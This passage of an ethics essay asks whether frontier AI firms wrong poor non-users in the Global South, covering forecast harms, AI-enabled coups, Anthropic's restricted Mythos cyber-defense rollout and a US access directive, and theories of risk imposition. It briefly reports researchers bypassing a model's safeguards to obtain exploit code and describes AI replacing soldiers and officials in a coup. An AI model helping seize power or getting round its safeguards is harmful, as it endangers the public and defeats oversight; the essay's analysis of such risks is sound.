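The survey compared users, developers and industries, not countries, and 79% of its experts came from Europe or North America. It therefore provides no direct evidence that people in poorer countries are in more danger. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make that case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, which they expect within five to ten years.

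Abungu and colleagues argue that AI will interact badly with weaknesses that many countries in the Global South share. These include weak state institutions, economies that depend on cheap labor, recurring wars, high trust in technology, and cultures with little influence abroad. They foresee six kinds of harm: poorer economic prospects, more destructive wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, further loss of cultural standing, and catastrophe from AI systems that don't act on human values, possibly including extinction.

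They describe the economic harm in some detail. Poor countries have traditionally grown by selling things that cheap labor can produce. AI first replaces mental work done online, such as telemarketing and IT support. Companies in rich countries have moved much of this work to places like India and the Philippines, but with AI they bring it home and automate it. Later, better robots do the same to factory work. The poorer countries lose export income, while most of the gains go to the countries that develop AI, which have the skilled workers and infrastructure to exploit it.

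Each step is plausible, but the whole argument is a forecast. It rests mainly on economic reasoning by Anton Korinek, Joseph Stiglitz and others about what would happen if machines replaced cheap labor on a large scale. It applies better to a call center worker in Manila than to the farmer, who sells nothing a chatbot could produce, although her son may have been hoping for a job in a garment factory.

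The argument about war has a better-supported premise, since wars are concentrated in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a government in 2020, and more than 50 between non-government armed groups in 2017. The claim that AI would make such wars larger, more frequent and deadlier is a prediction. It could be right, but the number of past wars doesn't support it, because those wars happened without highly capable AI.

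Abungu and colleagues also cite Myanmar as a country with weak institutions where a foreign technology did serious damage. Less than 1% of people there had internet access when the country opened up in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used social media to spread hate speech and false stories, which made ethnic violence worse. People didn't need to be online to become victims of that violence. This is evidence that people can suffer from a technology that they don't use and that foreign companies designed with other countries in mind. But the evidence is about social media, not AI, and one case can't show how often such harm happens.

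Extinction, the worst of the six harms, fits the overall argument awkwardly because it would be no worse for the Global South than for anyone else. The harms that would fall mainly on the Global South, such as lost exports and cultural decline, are serious but are not the kind of catastrophe that AI firms warn about. War and dictatorship come closest to being catastrophes of that kind that would also fall mainly on the Global South.

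### Would coups with AI's help come first in weaker states?

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep the ministries running. Coups have failed because these people refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, so that a handful of people who control the AI would no longer need anyone else's consent.

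Some writers on AI governance add that such a coup would happen first in countries that import advanced AI rather than build it. These countries often have weaker courts and less independent newspapers. Their governments can't inspect or correct the models they depend on, and the developers are likely to pay more attention to abuses at home than in a small foreign market. A foreign government or company might even help with the coup in return for mining rights. On this view, would-be dictators in richer countries could later copy the methods that worked.

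Coups are more common in weaker states. Since 2020 soldiers have seized power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, none of which is a rich democracy. Imported technology may also have helped some governments in weaker states against their opponents. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The claim that AI will make coups easier is still a prediction, because nobody has yet carried out a coup that depended on it.

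Recent coups can also support the opposite conclusion, that AI adds less danger in weaker states than in some stronger ones. In Niger, the president's own guard detained him in 2023, evidently without AI. Where a coup is already feasible, AI may not add much to the danger. It could make more of a difference in a country where a coup is now almost impossible because thousands of people would refuse to take part, especially if the army and civil service already run on software. That describes the United States better than Niger. Weaker states may well see the first coup that involves AI, but that wouldn't show that AI increases their danger the most.

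A coup in her own capital would be a disaster for the farmer, even if historians never counted it as a global catastrophe. Her distance from AI protects her least from this kind of danger, because whoever takes power decides who gets fertilizer, land and food aid.

### Cyber defense in 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns what might happen. In a real case from 2026, an AI firm had a powerful tool for cybersecurity protection and had to decide who would get it.

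Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could use to break in. Anthropic didn't release it to the public because a list of such flaws would help attackers as much as the companies trying to fix them. In April 2026, it gave roughly 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could search their own code first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

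Anthropic then announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose partners for whom a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most of them it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Choosing by the number of people an attack would affect is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places, but it ignores how badly each person would be affected. A rural lender with 40,000 customers would never qualify, even if an attack would cost all of them their savings.

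Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a TechCrunch article that names 14 countries where the new partners are reportedly located. The list comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Eight of the countries are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one usually counted as part of the Global South. The list may be incomplete, and a partner in Sweden may well write software that a hospital in Malawi uses.

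### The June directive

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

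The order also affected people whose job is to stop attacks. It covered cyber defenders from international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It even affected the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency that was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

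Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Nobody had Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but some partners kept the older Mythos Preview |
| June 26 | The government allowed around 100 organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |
| By September 10 | The EU's cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |

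The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but foreign defenders waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations and was still discussing its other partners with the government, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The EU agency ENISA was offered access to Mythos in late May. During the shutdown it learned that it would get none, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 more than three months after the offer. A central bank in a small African country, without the EU's lawyers and diplomats, could hardly expect to get access sooner.

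The government had a reason to act. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replies that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the order prevented very little harm. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If the government was right about the danger, the order protected foreigners too, including people who had never heard of Fable 5.

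### Does selective protection leave the poor less safe?

CGAP, a partnership at the World Bank that works on financial services for poor people, warned in a guide that small lenders and mobile-money firms might be left out of this kind of protection. Mobile money lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account. If thieves empty the translator's bank account, European law generally obliges her bank to refund her. A market trader in a country with weak regulators may keep all her savings in mobile money, and if thieves take them, she may never get them back. The trader is also more vulnerable to the same attack, and the company that holds her money is less likely to have the best tools for preventing it.

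People can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. Companies worldwide use the same operating systems, routers and free software components. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in one of these, the update is usually available to every customer, including a small lender in Zambia. In 2021, for example, researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a free component in software on hundreds of millions of devices, and volunteers published a repair that anyone could install.

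Restricting access also keeps the model away from criminals. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, the small lender could have used it, but so could anyone trying to rob the lender. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while the lender has to fix every important one, perhaps with a single IT employee. Anthropic says AI can now find so many flaws that the bottleneck is checking, reporting and repairing them. So a public release would probably have made the market trader less safe.

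But a repair helps only if someone installs it. Microsoft published an update in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used two months later, yet WannaCry still spread to about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. If that can happen in a rich country, it can happen to a lender with old or unlicensed software. Publishing a repair can also make things worse for people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Thousands of new repairs would protect companies that install them, but would also help criminals find flaws in everyone else's software.

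Shared repairs also do nothing for software that only a few companies use. If a local contractor wrote the lender's account system ten years ago, no Glasswing partner will look at it. Mobile money may be easier to protect, since many services run on platforms from a few large suppliers, such as Ericsson and Huawei. Adding one of these suppliers as a partner could make millions of poor customers safer, though Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese-owned companies would presumably rule out Huawei.

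The trader is probably better off under selective access than she would be if everyone had Mythos. She would be better off still if the roughly 200 partners included more of the companies that handle poor people's money, and adding them would hardly make the model easier for criminals to get. CGAP's warning is therefore reasonable, although opening the model to everyone would be a poor remedy.

It is much harder to say whether she would be better off if nobody had built such a model. Anthropic expects many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, and some might release theirs without safeguards. In that case, Project Glasswing gives defenders a valuable head start. But Anthropic is also one of the companies in the race that makes the head start necessary. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will likely need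 such tools, and Project Glasswing includes only about 200 organizations.

Software is also unusually easy to protect for people without access, because once someone has written a fix, copying it to another million computers costs almost nothing. Vaccines need factories, refrigerators and nurses, and a dose sent to Berlin can't go to the farmer's district. In an engineered pandemic, her protection would depend on how quickly other countries were willing to share vaccines, and they were slow to share COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

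## Whether imposing a risk on people who do not gain is a distinct wrong

If vaccines and software repairs would reach the farmer late or not at all, it matters whether anyone may put her in danger in the first place. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has injured no one, yet most people would say he wronged the pedestrians he passed. The farmer might have a similar complaint against frontier AI firms, even if no catastrophe ever happens. In premises, it runs:

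1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to serious harm, although good enough reasons can override it.
2. Two things can justify exposing a person: her own consent, or her share in an arrangement that benefits her.
3. Frontier AI firms expose the farmer to a risk of serious harm.
4. She has not consented, and she does not gain.
5. So nobody has justified the exposure to her.

The experts' estimates of how much AI endangers the farmer are very uncertain, and the example stipulates that she gains nothing. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about consent and benefit. The conclusion that a firm cannot justify the risk to her follows only if these are the only ways to justify a risk to someone, so a firm could answer her by naming a third. Even if a firm cannot justify the risk to her, it might still be right to impose it if enough was at stake for other people.

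### A right that reasons can override

Almost nobody thinks the right not to be exposed to risk is absolute. Suppose a farmer's neighbor burns his stubble every year, and the fire could spread to her maize. Her goat could kick his child. If both had an unconditional right against such dangers, neither could farm. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights* (2012), therefore holds that nobody may expose another person to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), similarly holds that only some risks require the other person's consent, and that at least sometimes the person who imposes a risk owes compensation if it leads to harm.

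What the right protects is less obvious when the harm never comes. It may protect people from fear, but as Steigleder points out, they often don't know about the danger, and the farmer presumably doesn't.

The philosopher Stephen Perry, whose work Steigleder discusses, denies that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose a toxin at a workplace makes a quarter of the workers ill. If the world is deterministic, each worker either has the features that let the toxin cause the disease or doesn't. "A 25% risk" then describes the group and our ignorance about its members, and adds nothing to what happens to any one of them. Claire Finkelstein disagrees, arguing that the risk itself is a kind of harm. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights, because people have an interest in the security of their lives and health as well as in life and health themselves. So the farmer's complaint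 doesn't depend on whether risks are harms.

Steigleder also distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone who breaks a cabin window to save a freezing hiker infringes the owner's property right but doesn't violate it, because saving the hiker is a sufficient reason. An AI firm could likewise admit that it infringes the farmer's right and claim a sufficient reason, which raises the question of what would count as one.

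### A fair system of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tests a series of rules for when imposing a risk is acceptable. The first, which underlies ordinary risk analysis, is that the benefit must outweigh the risk, whoever receives it. Under this rule, a Swedish factory could make its neighbors ill as long as the rest of the country gained more than they lost.

Hansson then tries the opposite extreme and requires that the person at risk receive a benefit that outweighs the risk. This would prohibit nearly everything people do. For example, strangers who drive around Stockholm might run him over, and he gains nothing from their driving.

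He avoids this problem by considering exchanges of risk. Drivers can accept the risk from one another's driving because each of them also gets to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. Suppose you live near a factory that makes product A, which you never buy, and you use product B, whose factory pollutes a distant town. Someone in that town uses A and not B. Neither of you gains from the factory near your own home, but you both gain from a system that allows both factories.

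A system can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society with a protected upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds fairness to his final rule, which requires a risk to a person to be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this a preliminary proposal. His later book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) has a chapter on fair exchanges of risk, with sections on reciprocal risks and on justice and equal influence.

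Under the rule, a firm has to give reasons for exposing this particular woman to the danger, because showing that AI is worth the danger overall is no longer enough.

Consent is of little practical use here, so the farmer's share in the benefits matters more than her consent. Nobody asked her, but a firm could hardly ask eight billion people, and Hansson points out that if everyone had a veto, nobody could drive a car or heat a house with coal. Some philosophers ask instead what people *would* agree to, but people weigh risks against gains differently, and Hansson has not found a convincing account of what they would all accept.

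A firm might reply that she already has a share of the benefits, because she owes her steel tools, fertilizer and childhood vaccinations to a civilization that lets people try risky new things, and AI is the latest of these. The example of the two factories seems to support this reply, since you gain nothing from the one next to your house.

But one general permission covers both factories, since neither product would exist if the law didn't tolerate small amounts of local pollution. The farmer's tools and vaccines depended on permission to run limited risks, which may kill some people but leave a society able to recover and learn, rather than on permission to risk killing everyone. She could keep nearly everything technology has given her under a rule that allows only limited risks.

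Fossil fuels are an awkward case for this answer, because they made much of her fertilizer possible but turned out to endanger people everywhere. But nobody knew about that danger when the first coal mines opened, whereas the heads of leading AI firms have signed a warning about extinction from AI. Without a limit like this, a firm could justify any new danger by citing the benefits of past inventions such as penicillin.

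### When the total is positive and one person loses

A small calculation shows how Hansson's rule differs from adding up everyone's gains and losses. Let *p* be the extra probability of catastrophe that frontier AI brings, compared with some safer alternative. Let *L* be what a person loses in the catastrophe, and *b* what she gains if it doesn't happen. Her expected result is

(1 − p)b − pL.

Suppose *p* is 1% and *L* is 100 for everyone.

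| Person | Benefit b | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 10 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 | 8.9 |
| Translator | 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 | 0.98 |
| Farmer | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 100 | −1 |

The total is 8.88, so an analyst who looks only at the total would go ahead, although the farmer loses. To find out how much she would have to gain to come out even, set the expected result to zero and solve for *b*:

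b = pL / (1 − p) = 1 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01.

This is the *break-even benefit*. The translator gets about twice as much, and the farmer gets none of it.

The values of *p* and *L* are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. At a probability of 10%, the break-even benefit is 11.1, and even the investor loses. At 0.1%, it is about 0.1, a thousandth of what each person stands to lose.

Expected value may also understate how bad extinction would be, because adding up the losses of people now alive leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Hansson further objects to relying on averages. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance variation averages out over so many accidents. Humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no long run over which outcomes average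 out.

A utilitarian could say that the total already includes the farmer's loss, which counts as much as anyone else's, and that she can't ask for more. Hansson replies with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only repairman, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1% chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Sending in the repairman gives the lower total of expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to expose one person to such a high risk.

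Many people would send the repairman in, especially if he volunteered. His case also differs from the farmer's, because he would face far more danger than anyone else. The farmer faces about as much danger of extinction as the investor does, but gets nothing for it. The people who live beside the Swedish factory are a closer match, although they get more of the pollution as well as less of the money.

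Neither example refutes utilitarianism, and a convinced utilitarian will accept both results. But the only reason the total of 8.88 gives the farmer to run this risk is that other people gain. She might accept that reason if the gain were other people's lives, but it is much weaker if the gain is mostly more money for people who are already richer than she is. The investor could give her 1.01 of his benefit and still expect 7.9 for himself, though whether such a payment would settle the matter is a separate question. Unless someone pays her, the claim that "everyone could be better off" does not apply to her.

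The total also depends on how many farmers there are, so someone who cares only about totals still has to count the people who gain nothing. The investor and the translator together expect to gain 9.88, and ten farmers for each such pair would make the total negative.

### Who endangers whom

Hansson's exchanges include benefits as well as dangers, but Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, considers only the dangers. He argues that under accident law, people must put up with *reciprocal risks*, which they impose on each other in roughly equal measure, but can claim damages for harm from nonreciprocal ones. Two airplanes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, while a pilot also endangers the people on the ground, who pose no comparable risk to him.

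Fletcher uses this to explain several old cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, water from a landowner's new reservoir flooded a neighboring coal mine, and the courts made him pay. The mine had posed no such danger to him. Fletcher thinks the courts would have decided differently in textile country, where many mill owners had reservoirs. He treats animals the same way. Most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbors, and these risks roughly cancel out, but someone who keeps a wild animal imposes more risk than the neighbors do.

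This partly answers the objection that people impose small risks on each other all the time. The farmer's goat and her neighbor's fire create roughly mutual risks. The risks among frontier AI firms may also be mutual, since each firm endangers the others' staff about as much as its own. But the farmer bears the risk these firms create without imposing a similar one on them, since nothing she does could cause a catastrophe in San Francisco.

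Everyday risks aren't always mutual, however, because some people walk everywhere and never drive. A review of John Oberdiek's book on risk in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, suggests that there may be more reason to treat the danger to such pedestrians most seriously, because they are more vulnerable. But it also warns against condemning too many risks where the danger is mutual and most people share the benefits.

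Fletcher's principle is of limited use to the farmer because it doesn't depend on who gains. Like the farmer, the translator doesn't endanger the firm, though her subscription helps fund its work. On Fletcher's account, she therefore has nearly the same complaint as the farmer, as does almost everyone else outside the industry.

Fletcher's remedy is also compensation, and he doesn't think a nonreciprocal risk is by itself a reason to ban an activity. He describes compensation as a substitute for the equal security the victim should have had. After extinction, nobody could pay or receive compensation. Fletcher doesn't discuss such a case, but if that substitute is impossible, reducing the risk seems to be the only way left to respect the victim's right to equal security.

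Fletcher accepts two excuses for imposing a risk: compulsion, and ignorance that a person could not have avoided. In one case, a court excused a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab because a gunman was on the running board, although the cab then endangered a crowd of pedestrians. An AI firm that argued it had no choice, because less careful rivals would build the technology anyway, would have a weaker excuse than the driver. He had a few seconds to decide and a gun beside him, while a firm plans its models over years and knows of the danger. Even if the firm had a good excuse, the farmer's complaint would stand, because for Fletcher an excuse makes it unfair to require this person to pay but does not remove the victim's right.

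### The person under the flight path

Elizabeth Ashford and Rahul Kumar have used air travel to test what people owe to those they put at risk. Endörfer (2025) takes up their example in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies and lives under a busy flight path. His lifetime chance of being hit by falling debris is one in a million, and ten million people are in the same position. One day a piece of an airplane falls on his field, and he loses his left arm.

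Jeb hasn't consented to air travel, and in the example he gains nothing from it, though a real Amish farmer might get a medicine that came by air. If only consent or benefit could justify imposing a risk on someone, nobody could justify air travel to him. Yet hardly anyone thinks that merely flying over people like Jeb wrongs them. The premise therefore seems too strict, and critics of AI firms who rely on it need to explain what makes flying acceptable.

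Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers an explanation. On this theory, an action is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and doesn't add them up. Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any single person's objection to discomfort, so the theory forbids killing him, however many people would benefit.

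Contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint:

- The *ex ante* view measures it beforehand. Jeb then has only a one-in-a-million chance of injury to complain of, while travelers would certainly lose something important if flying stopped. This view permits air travel.
- The *ex post* view measures it afterwards. Of ten million people, about ten will suffer an injury, and each of them can object with the full weight of a lost arm. This view forbids air travel unless the victims receive enough compensation.

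Kumar takes the ex ante view, but he wants airlines to meet standards of care and victims to have a claim to compensation. Endörfer doubts that the ex ante view can support the right kind of compensation. If $500,000 would compensate for a lost arm, everyone under the flight path could get 50 cents in advance, which has the same expected value, and Jeb would get nothing more after his accident. Endörfer calls this callous and prefers the ex post view. Korbinian Rüger also prefers the ex post view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), arguing that judging risks in advance has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept.

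Death is a harder case, because no payment can make up for it. Endörfer accepts that if the debris would kill Jeb, and no traveler would lose anything comparable by staying home, airlines perhaps shouldn't fly over people's homes at all, especially if the residents are too poor to fly or don't want to.

How does an AI catastrophe compare? Here is Jeb's position next to the farmer's, with the illustrative 1% as a risk of extinction.

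| | Jeb | The farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance of harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that anyone is a victim | nearly 100% | 1% |
| Average number of victims | 10 | about 80 million |
| Compensation afterwards | possible for an injury | impossible |

The ex post view gives an odd result here. Endörfer counts a harm at full weight only if somebody will almost certainly suffer it. Debris will almost certainly hit someone, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies in an AI catastrophe. On this view, firms may therefore discount the farmer's complaint, even though her risk is 10,000 times Jeb's. Endörfer has in mind routine activities such as flying, where accidents are independent of one another, and leaves open how to discount less likely harms. But a theory should not be stricter about falling airplane parts than about extinction.

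The ex ante view doesn't clearly favor the farmer either. In the worked example, she expects to lose 1 if firms go ahead, and the investor expects to miss out on 8.9 if they don't. His complaint is stronger, so she couldn't reasonably reject the risk. If the loss were 500 instead of 100, she would expect to lose 5 and he would expect to miss out on 4.9, so her complaint would be slightly stronger. The answer depends on how much worse it is to die than to forgo an investor's profit, and a ratio of 50 to 1 doesn't seem high.

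Aaron James, who also defends the ex ante view, gives an example where benefit matters more directly. Ambulances that run red lights endanger everyone a little, and people accept this because each of them has a good chance of needing an ambulance. This reasoning does not extend to the farmer's exposure to frontier AI, because the farmer has no similar chance of benefiting from it.

Endörfer adds that ambulances should also save more lives than they take. Suppose that speeding ambulances kill one person and that two would die if they kept to the ordinary rules. The complaints on both sides are equally serious, and the extra life saved by speeding can break the tie. This justification depends on neither consent nor benefit to the victim. By the same reasoning, a firm that imposes a 1% risk of extinction would need to expect its work to save over 80 million lives that would be lost on a slower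 path. That is more people than die in a year from all causes. It might be possible if AI led to cures for major diseases a few years sooner, but benefits such as faster translation and higher share prices wouldn't count.

The premise about consent and benefit needs amending to allow for Jeb and the ambulances. Someone who neither consents nor gains may still have to accept a risk if it is very small, those who create it take proper care, and victims get adequate compensation. She may also have to accept it if imposing it protects more people from equally serious harms. Airlines can plausibly meet the first three conditions as long as the debris injures people rather than killing them. Frontier AI firms can't compensate anyone after extinction, and whether they take proper care is disputed.

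### How small is small enough

The firms could still say that the probability is negligible. Robert Nozick saw that theories of rights have trouble with this reply, because if stealing a penny violates someone's rights, there is no minimum size for a harm, and it is hard to see where a minimum probability would come from. Steigleder's solution is to consider the effects of a general rule. Banning some risks, probably including ordinary driving, would restrict people's freedom too much. A general permission for others would damage people's well-being too much. Letting any company with enough computer chips risk everyone's life looks like a clear case of this, unless the risk really is tiny.

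According to Hansson, the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that people do accept these levels of risk, but that this doesn't make the levels acceptable.

Even the low estimates from forecasting tournaments don't clearly fall below these limits. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity is 0.01% to 0.35%, an average person's chance of dying in it is between 1 in 100,000 and roughly 1 in 3,000, or higher if the catastrophe is larger. The low end is at the edge of what people usually ignore, and the high end is about three times the loosest limit. If the true risk is below that range, the farmer's complaint is about as weak as Jeb's would be if nothing had hit him.

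A firm could also divide the risk until each part looks negligible. If 20 model releases together create a risk of 1 in 5,000, each adds only about 1 in 100,000, but the farmer faces all 20. Hansson's rule avoids this problem because it applies to a whole system of risk-taking rather than to each release.

### Whether users have the same complaint

The translator might wonder why her subscription should weaken her complaint. It lets her finish work an hour earlier, but few people would accept a 1% chance of death for that. She gains in the worked example only because it assumes the catastrophe is just 50 times as bad for her as the chatbot is good. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even benefit rises to 10.1, and the investor expects to lose 0.1, the translator 8.02 and the farmer 10. The farmer's expected loss is then only about a quarter larger than the translator's.

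Consent doesn't restore the moral difference between people who gain from AI and people who don't. The translator agreed to pay for a chatbot, but no one asked her to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for it. Canceling her subscription would hardly make her safer.

This objection is largely right. When the danger is great enough, a firm wrongs users and non-users for much the same reason, and the farmer's lack of benefit adds little. But the translator has more to prove than the farmer does. Her complaint depends on estimates of *p* and *L* that nobody can make with confidence, so a firm can tell her, perhaps sincerely, that the risk is very low and that her benefit outweighs it. It can't make this argument to the farmer, who has no benefit to outweigh even a very low risk.

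The farmer's complaint also doesn't depend on her attitude to risk. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects to common contractualist limits on risk because cautious people could reasonably reject what bolder people would accept. It proposes calculating a population's average attitude to risk and allowing only risks below the level that average implies. That could settle a dispute between the translator and a more cautious colleague, who weigh the same gain against the same danger differently. But the farmer faces a possible loss with no possible gain, which even someone who loves gambling would turn down. An average that included millions of investors and subscribers could hide her objection.

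In the original example, where *L* is 100, each person breaks even at a different probability of catastrophe. Below about 2%, only the farmer loses. Between 2% and 9.1%, the translator loses too. Above 9.1%, all three lose, including the investor, and the firm can't justify the risk by pointing to what any of them gains. A real farmer who gets a useful weather forecast from a frontier model, worth perhaps 0.1 on the same scale, would break even at about 0.1%. Her complaint would then depend on estimates, as everyone else's does, although a much smaller probability of catastrophe would make her worse off.

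## Whether the world's poor have reason to want the risk taken

A weather forecast is a small benefit, but AI might one day do much more for the farmer. She is poorer than the translator in Berlin and further from a doctor, so she has more to gain. A firm could therefore reply to her complaint that if it slows down for her sake, her child may die of a disease that faster AI would have helped to cure.

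This is a better reply than pointing to other people's benefits, because it appeals to her own interests. Whether it works depends on how large her gains would be and whether she would lose them if firms went more slowly.

### What the World Bank and the IMF forecast

AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, mainly by making expert help easier to get, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and crop advisers, and training enough of them takes generations. AI can bring some of their expertise to people who would otherwise never meet an expert. In Ghana, pupils using Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gained nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI increased the number of patients screened each day for diabetic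 eye disease by 40%.

The promise depends on governments quickly closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, as the World Bank stressed when it released the report in August. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, and nearly nine out of ten 10-year-olds can't read a simple text. By mid-2026, only one of the world's 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy. The World Bank also concedes in the report that there is little definitive evidence so far that AI is speeding up growth or improving services at scale.

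One of the report's best examples is a saving of up to $560 per small farmer from AI weather forecasts in Telangana, India. The figure seems to come from the trial by Burlig and colleagues, whose forecast did not use the new AI weather models, so it is weak evidence of what a faster AI industry could do for farmers.

The World Bank's figures on jobs are reassuring at first sight. Generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. If no job falls into both groups, that leaves about 79% of jobs that AI neither threatens nor improves much, and the farmer's is probably one of them. The figures also describe what AI can do with mental work. The report itself expects larger effects if AI spreads to manual tasks. (Its foreword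 gives different numbers, less than a tenth of jobs against more than a third, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

The IMF's forecast, which is for output, is much more modest. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) combines estimates of how far AI could affect each sub-Saharan economy with scenarios for how quickly people adopt it. With better electricity, internet access and digital skills, AI could make the region's economy about 4% larger over a decade, according to CNA's *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve*. Without these improvements, Martin Schindler expects many countries to gain just 0.2%, which he calls a rounding error. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (IPS, 2026) applies the 0.2% to GDP, but *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed* (Paul, 2026) gives 0.2% for productivity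 and 0.4% for GDP.

For someone who earns $600 a year and shares equally in the growth, a 4% gain would add $24 a year by the end of the decade, and a 0.2% gain would add $1.20. An economy that grows by 2% a year gains 4% in about two years anyway. A century of growth at that rate would multiply incomes by seven, so "a century in a decade" is not a forecast of income.

Neither forecast accounts for the chance of a catastrophe. The World Bank's list of risks includes lost call-center jobs, biased software, fraud, cybercrime and dependence on foreign suppliers. Schindler and colleagues think the region's main concern is slow adoption rather than disruption. In the foreword to the World Bank's report, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to leave the rich world to agonize over whether AI will doom humanity. He may only mean that a finance minister in Malawi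 can do a lot to improve the electricity supply but can't influence OpenAI. But a catastrophe would affect Malawi too, so a forecast that leaves it out can't show that the risk is worth taking for the people there.

The forecasts are also weak evidence that slowing down frontier AI would hurt the poor. The gap between 0.2% and 4% comes from power lines, internet connections and training, none of which depends on how soon the next frontier model is finished. Gill shares Mahler and colleagues' preference for small AI tools. The World Bank attributes many of the gains so far to predictive AI, which makes forecasts or assigns scores rather than generating text.

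Local developers, however, often build their tools on models that large companies release for anyone to adapt, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The share of notable new models released this way has been falling since 2020. If a slowdown also stopped these releases, the farmer might wait longer for a chatbot that speaks her language.

### A much larger prize

The firm's reply is stronger if AI eventually does far more than these forecasts expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He considers only what would be best for people alive now, not for future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and even reverse aging. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that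 will otherwise kill the patient.

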